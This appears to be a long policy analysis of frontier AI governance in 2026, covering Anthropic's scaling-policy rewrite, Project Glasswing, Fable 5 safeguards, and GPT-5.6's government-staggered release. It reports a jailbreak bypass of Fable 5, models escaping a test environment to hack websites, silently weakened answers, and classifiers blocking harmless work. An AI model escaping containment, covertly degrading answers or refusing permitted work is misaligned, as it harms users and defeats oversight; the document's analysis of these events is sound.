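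Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory study had finished, stronger models were available. Second, governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

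Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In the first reason, Anthropic largely concedes what Campos had said in 2023, but this is an argument for better thresholds or a wider safety margin, and the Opus 4 release had just shown that a company can act under uncertainty. The third reason is stronger, but it also counts against withdrawing the promise to pause. If nobody can build the safeguards for ASL-4, then the old policy, on a plain reading, would have forced Anthropic to stop for years. The promise would have mattered most then, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to keep it. Anthropic's defence is that the realistic alternative was to define ASL-4 so loosely that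 it was sure to comply, which would have been worse because the rule would only have looked strict.

Critics disagreed about how much credit this honesty deserves. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a blog post on the change, preferred an open retreat to a silent one, but concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would from now on release whatever it could justify to itself. A companion post said the rewrite broke a promise that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

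Anthropic must now publish a *risk report* every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally, and a *roadmap* of safety goals against which it grades itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway. Outsiders can now see more of the company's reasoning than they could in 2023, but, as GovAI notes, they still depend on what it reports about itself.

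### Version 3.4 and the threshold for automated research

The version in force, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Decisions under it rest more on extended arguments than on test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims, with varying confidence, about the danger of models pursuing their own goals. It rates severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", but says that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

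The most important threshold in version 3.4 concerns *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if developers achieve that in one year.

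The July revision made this threshold harder to meet in one respect. Anthropic does not count it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. It reasons that such a trend may continue without becoming self-reinforcing. However, the tools would still be doing much of the research, and the risk of losing track of what they do would be no smaller.

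In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of the risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The public version gave the factor only as less than 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

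On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it. But Zinner points out that some of Anthropic's forecasts remain confidential, so outsiders cannot check the decision.

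Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development or release. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for misconduct by employees or models, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a version of the last goal in October, limited to its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. A risk report that covers a model over the threshold must also go to an outside reviewer if the public version omits important information.

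The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied to the Opus 4 release, had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model that crossed it needed, at a minimum, security that could withstand attacks by states. By contrast, version 3.4 recommends roughly that level of security to the industry and commits Anthropic only to research towards it.

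Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models and a delay in training, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy allowed this slowdown but did not require it. Amodei still called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

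### What a rival's release changes

A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The argument is that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds little *marginal risk*. To use this provision, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that address the same problem.

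| Policy | When the developer must wait | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Required safeguards are missing | It may lower the requirements if a rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It has a clear lead, or its rivals are all demonstrably careful (highly capable models only) | Outside those two cases, it makes no promise to delay |
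| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Before deployment at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | It may adjust its safeguards after a rival develops or releases a comparable model without similar ones |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Before external release, until a company body accepts the safety case | It treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, of limited value if only one developer adopts them |

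OpenAI attaches the most conditions to its exception. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model exists, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards.

The policies also treat uncertainty differently, which matters because companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it cannot confirm what a rival has done. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the promise to delay does not apply without clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

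Under any of these clauses, one developer can relax its requirements because a second has, a third can then cite both, and each can truthfully argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. The GPT-2 releases had a similar problem, because each step looked minor next to the one before. A careful company that refuses any exception could end up with no influence over a technology that others build regardless. But a marginal-risk argument depends on the rival's model being equally available and useful to an attacker, and developers have a commercial interest in believing that it is.

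### How outsiders score the written policies

SaferAI, Campos's organisation, later graded the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Campos and Henry Papadatos scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20.

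The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every point would score 52 percent, compared with 35 percent for the highest-scoring framework. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

One party to the 2023 dispute helped write this test, which gives higher scores for the kind of risk management he had asked for. Anyone who thinks numerical estimates of unprecedented catastrophes are mostly guesswork will care less about a low score. The scores also measure what companies wrote, so a company can raise its score by promising more than it will do.

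The Future of Life Institute grades conduct as well as documents. For its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, including their safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Both assessments predate Anthropic's rewrite, so neither shows how much dropping the promise to pause would have lowered its rating.

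## Claude Mythos: access for defenders before the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software under Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large jump in capabilities over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

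The worrying capability was hacking. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an attacker break in, steal data or crash a machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

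Anthropic traced these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. They are hard to remove because the same abilities let a model repair code and break it.

A smaller group of outsiders had tried the model before the announcement. Anthropic chose the restricted launch after receiving their feedback, which the company's Logan Graham called "overwhelmingly clear" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

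### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could scan their own systems and *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

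The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million *tokens* (short chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

Wider release depended on new safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try them first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. It did not set a date or say how well the safeguards had to perform.

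On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

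### The argument for a head start

Glasswing is a case of differential access. The argument for giving defenders access first is that they and attackers look for the same flaws. If the people who maintain a program find a flaw first, they can issue a *patch*, a corrected version of the code, and an attacker who later gets an equally good model will no longer find that flaw. If the attacker gets the model first, or both get it on the same day, the defender has to repair every flaw, because the attacker needs only one that is still unpatched.

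Defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, whether from another developer, through theft or by bypassing the safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch. If defenders find 10,000 flaws but repair only 500 before attackers get such a model, attackers can rediscover the other 9,500. To judge whether a head start worked, a developer should count patches and compare the speed of patching with the speed at which rivals catch up.

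*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report published ten months before Glasswing, sets out three approaches for developers: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, with exceptions for chosen defenders, and Anthropic later moved towards Manage Access.

The report also distinguishes three kinds of defender. *Keystone defenders* are those that many others depend on. *Low-maturity critical actors* run essential services but have weak security. *Lower-criticality force multipliers* matter less as targets but can help others defend themselves. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly keystone defenders with large security teams that could use the model immediately. Many hospitals and water companies are low-maturity critical actors, and a model that produces hundreds of bug reports may be of little use to them if they lack the staff to act on the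 reports.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic gave no total for how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed.

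Anthropic disclosed more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By the same date, it had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. In the update, Anthropic attributed the gap partly to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly to maintainers being overloaded. Severe bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

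On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published figures that show where the findings accumulate. They cover every Claude model used in the scan and flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

People had reviewed about one finding in six. To move faster, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. This left the work of weeding out false alarms to volunteers who already had too much of it. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the findings they received.

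The dashboard had shown 421 patches around the start of September, so maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month. At that rate, the 4,458 unpatched reports would take more than three years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of the reports are surely false or trivial, and maintainers may fix others without telling anyone. But Anthropic expected attackers to have comparable models within a year, and errors in the count can't explain a gap of more than two years.

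Companies have patched their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the open-source total for the whole period to November. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. The comparison is rough, because the businesses were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for outside volunteers, but it suggests that many defenders gained more from a decent public model and an engineer with time to fix bugs than they would have from Mythos.

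In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. The ledger listed 202 fixes, while the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Five reports to the widely used program curl consisted of one real vulnerability, one harmless bug and three false alarms.

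Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings, 94.2 percent in November, is therefore less impressive than it looks. It includes real bugs that others had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because no attacker could reach them. Garrity criticized Anthropic's records as inconsistent, but still considered AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

### Was Mythos really better than public models?

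In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, noted that almost nothing had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Mythos Preview did well on some outside tests, however. Anthropic's May update reports that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. XBOW, a security company, called the model a significant step up on the company's test of attacks against websites. The model also came first on two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

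These tests mostly measure whether a model can carry out an attack, while Schneier was talking about finding flaws, so the two claims conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they fall short on the most sophisticated flaws and on exploiting what they find. If that is right, withholding Mythos did less to keep attackers from finding flaws than the announcement implied, and more to keep them from exploiting those flaws.

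Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret because publishing one would let attackers exploit it. It does publish a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once a patch is out and the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic did not invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was serious, which is what Schneier and Garrity doubted.

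### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable

On June 9, nine weeks after withholding the model from the public, Anthropic released a version of it to everyone as Claude Fable 5. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to existing Glasswing partners that day.

When a user sends Fable 5 a request, classifiers check whether it concerns a restricted subject. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic restricted three subjects:

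- Cybersecurity, including most of the steps in an attack as well as the exploits themselves.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but now diverted most requests in these fields.
- *Distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model on them.

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions on Mythos 5. It also planned to let a few biologists use the model with the biology restrictions lifted, but not the cybersecurity restrictions.

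On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it called its own safeguards robust enough and released the model. The more likely explanation is that its standard changed. On June 2 it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but on June 9 it accepted strong safeguards that would also block a lot of harmless work. A late breakthrough is also possible, since Anthropic had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. Accepting less precise safeguards may well have been the right choice, but Anthropic had never published the standard they had to meet, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they met it.

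There was decent evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outside testers paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch attackers first. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

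Over the following months, Anthropic widened access to the restricted version as well.

| Date in 2026 | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Existing Glasswing partners |
| August 21 | Scans by Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans |
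| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Everyone |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners |
| October 6 | Three levels of access with fewer blocks | Security professionals who apply and qualify |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences |

The August step let more defenders use Mythos without talking to it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct conversation with the model poses the greatest danger, because an attacker can then try to steer it. In Claude Security, a customer chooses code for Mythos to scan and receives a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. This suits a hospital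 or water company with a small security staff, which wants its software repaired and has no use for a hacking assistant. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and one of the main purposes was patching, where the backlog is.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Other Claude models stayed available.

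Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

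This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it is fairly strong here because anyone with access to those models can reproduce the specific outputs being compared. It does not settle whether the same trick could have unlocked something worse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if the government recalled every developer's models over narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would stop.

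Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government had let selected American organisations back onto Mythos 5 the week before. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones, when the public regained Fable 5, so some of the defenders Glasswing was supposed to prioritise waited longer than the public.

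Afterwards, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Governments could then say in advance how severe a jailbreak must be for them to act.

### What the split costs legitimate users

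By November, the arrangement was fairly settled. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, which anyone can use as Fable and which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use as Mythos. Approved applicants get the functions blocked in Fable at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

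Most users lose little from the safeguards. At the June launch, fewer than 5 percent of sessions fell back to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific computing tasks, and attributes the difference to the safeguards.

An average interruption rate does not show which users are affected, however. If biologists accounted for one session in 25, and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would be 4 percent but the product would be useless for biology. Something like this happened with Fable 5. Anthropic knew that diverting most biology requests would frustrate legitimate researchers, but accepted this because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It also said that opening the model to everyone else depended on diverting those requests. Dianne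 Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working to block fewer.

The safeguards also affect programmers. Security requests fall into three broad kinds: clearly harmless, clearly dangerous, and ambiguous, such as a request to find the weak points in a piece of code. Anthropic's classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests. They also block some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a trick that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added after the June shutdown flagged still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As a result, a developer who wants to check a program for holes before publishing it, which Glasswing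 was meant to encourage, may get an answer from a weaker model.

One of Fable 5's restrictions limited its help with developing advanced language models, at first without notifying users. Open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made the limits visible. A silent restriction is worse than a refusal because users cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model can produce, and may draw false conclusions from it.

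### Who chooses the defenders

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that security companies now compete on access to AI models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. The AI developers decide who gets that access. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was already running a similar two-tier system. Selective access let both companies sell dangerous functions while keeping them from most people, at a time when both were considering listing their shares.

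The list of launch partners partly supports the complaint. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products in competition with companies that didn't have Mythos. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Even the $100 million gift was in credits for Anthropic's own product, at a price Anthropic set, so it probably cost the company less than that and got large customers used to the model.

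Anthropic's announcements contain most of a reply to this objection. The company chose partners by how many people an attack on them would harm, and anyone using that measure would put the makers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment first. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, all its users benefit, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it has steadily widened access since. It charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, whereas a company trying to profit from the scarcity of Mythos would charge more for it.

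This reply is a good defence of the first fifty choices. It is a weaker defence of the next hundred and fifty, because Anthropic did not publish their names and nobody could compare them with the applicants it rejected. The reply also doesn't address the conflict of interest. Anthropic decides who is trustworthy enough for the full model, but it also sells to them, competes with some of them, and benefits when they build their defences around its product. Involving the US government changes who chooses, but it doesn't make the choice fairer to a hospital in another country.

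In April, Anthropic suggested as a remedy that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. In October, however, it opened a three-level programme of its own, into which the Glasswing partners were to move.

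## GPT-5.6: a release staggered at the government's request

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access to its new GPT-5.6 models, which it had planned to open to everyone at launch. Anthropic had itself chosen the first users of Mythos, but the US government was also involved in choosing the first users of GPT-5.6. The day before the release, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a staff memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" until the preview ended, according to The Information.

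### Thirteen days in preview

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Before the launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities. The White House's cybersecurity and science offices then asked the company to release the models to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

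OpenAI sent the government the names of customers for the preview, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's announcement calls these customers "trusted partners" and does not name them. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI expected to add customers the following week, but the list still had about 20 when the preview ended, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

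Much of the testing came before the preview. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to have its own models search for universal jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so the company placed it below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

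During the preview, outside experts hired by OpenAI kept attacking the safeguards. OpenAI also wanted to know how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, since a classifier could now pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the government's own tests. Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

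OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) points out that he did not describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the changes fixed a dangerous flaw or only adjusted a few filters.

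### What the executive order asks of developers

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some testing was already under way by then. In May, the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

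The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
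2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All of the order's requests to developers are voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The order contains no penalty for declining and does not specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

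Under the text of the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month without anyone violating it. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous just because it helped people make biological weapons would not be covered.

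GPT-5.6 did not go through this process, because officials had not built it yet. CAISI, which the order does not mention, tested the model while the partners were already using it. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

The order also deals with the patching backlog that slowed Project Glasswing. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, which companies can join voluntarily, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

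### Could OpenAI have refused?

The White House denies that it approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios when the preview ended, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which the think tank sees as an implicit threat to every other developer.

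Section 3(c) offers less protection than the official's answer implies. It creates no new licensing power, but officials keep the powers they already have under other laws, including export control. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A developer that refused a request would have to trust the government not to use those other powers. Meanwhile, the White House was pressing Meta to join the voluntary reviews, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

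Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not simply coerced. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI also considered the preview the best path to a wide release within weeks, but a company applying for a permit would reason the same way. In practice, OpenAI faced something close to a requirement, though no law set out what officials could ask for.

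### What has changed since June

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. The framework is not classified, but the administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

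Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials briefed on August 4. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several agencies share the review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Open models are exempt, although officials told companies they might add them later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

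The limit on employees could matter most. If it applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan (2026) suggests in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the government would be restricting internal deployment, which release rules usually don't cover. But officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, when staff may already have been using them for months. That same summer, OpenAI had a serious failure at an earlier stage. Between July 9, the day GPT-5.6 became public, and July 13, two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test environment carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to Hugging Face, the AI platform they broke into. At least one of the models was unreleased, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack.

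On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord covers training, which the June order does not, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

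The framework was still unpublished on October 13. That day, *The Many Open Questions*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress (2026), listed what remained unknown about it, including the basic question of which models it covers.

### A condition set outside the company

OpenAI wrote the conditions in its Preparedness Framework and can change them, but anyone can read them and object when a decision doesn't follow them. GPT-5.6 was ready for public release in June under those conditions. The government may have applied a stricter standard, or it may have applied the same standard and needed longer to check. The public cannot tell which because the government's threshold is classified.

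If OpenAI had ended the preview on its own judgement, it would also have defied the officials who had requested the preview. The company could promise customers only that general access would come "in the coming weeks".

Companies and officials also have different incentives. A company loses sales every week it waits, so it is tempted to stop testing early. Officials are tempted to wait too long, because they will be blamed if they clear a model that criminals then use, but hardly anybody will blame them if a delay keeps defenders from using the model to fix flaws. Officials did not wait too long with GPT-5.6, but that is only one case, and the president's own cabinet wanted a quick solution, so it is a poor guide to the next.

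### Security and commercial haste

Supporters of government review argue that intelligence agencies have secret information, which developers mostly lack, about what foreign hackers can do and which American systems are exposed. They add that if an attacker uses a new model to break into a power company, withdrawing the model afterwards will not undo the damage, so a few weeks of testing before release is a small burden by comparison.

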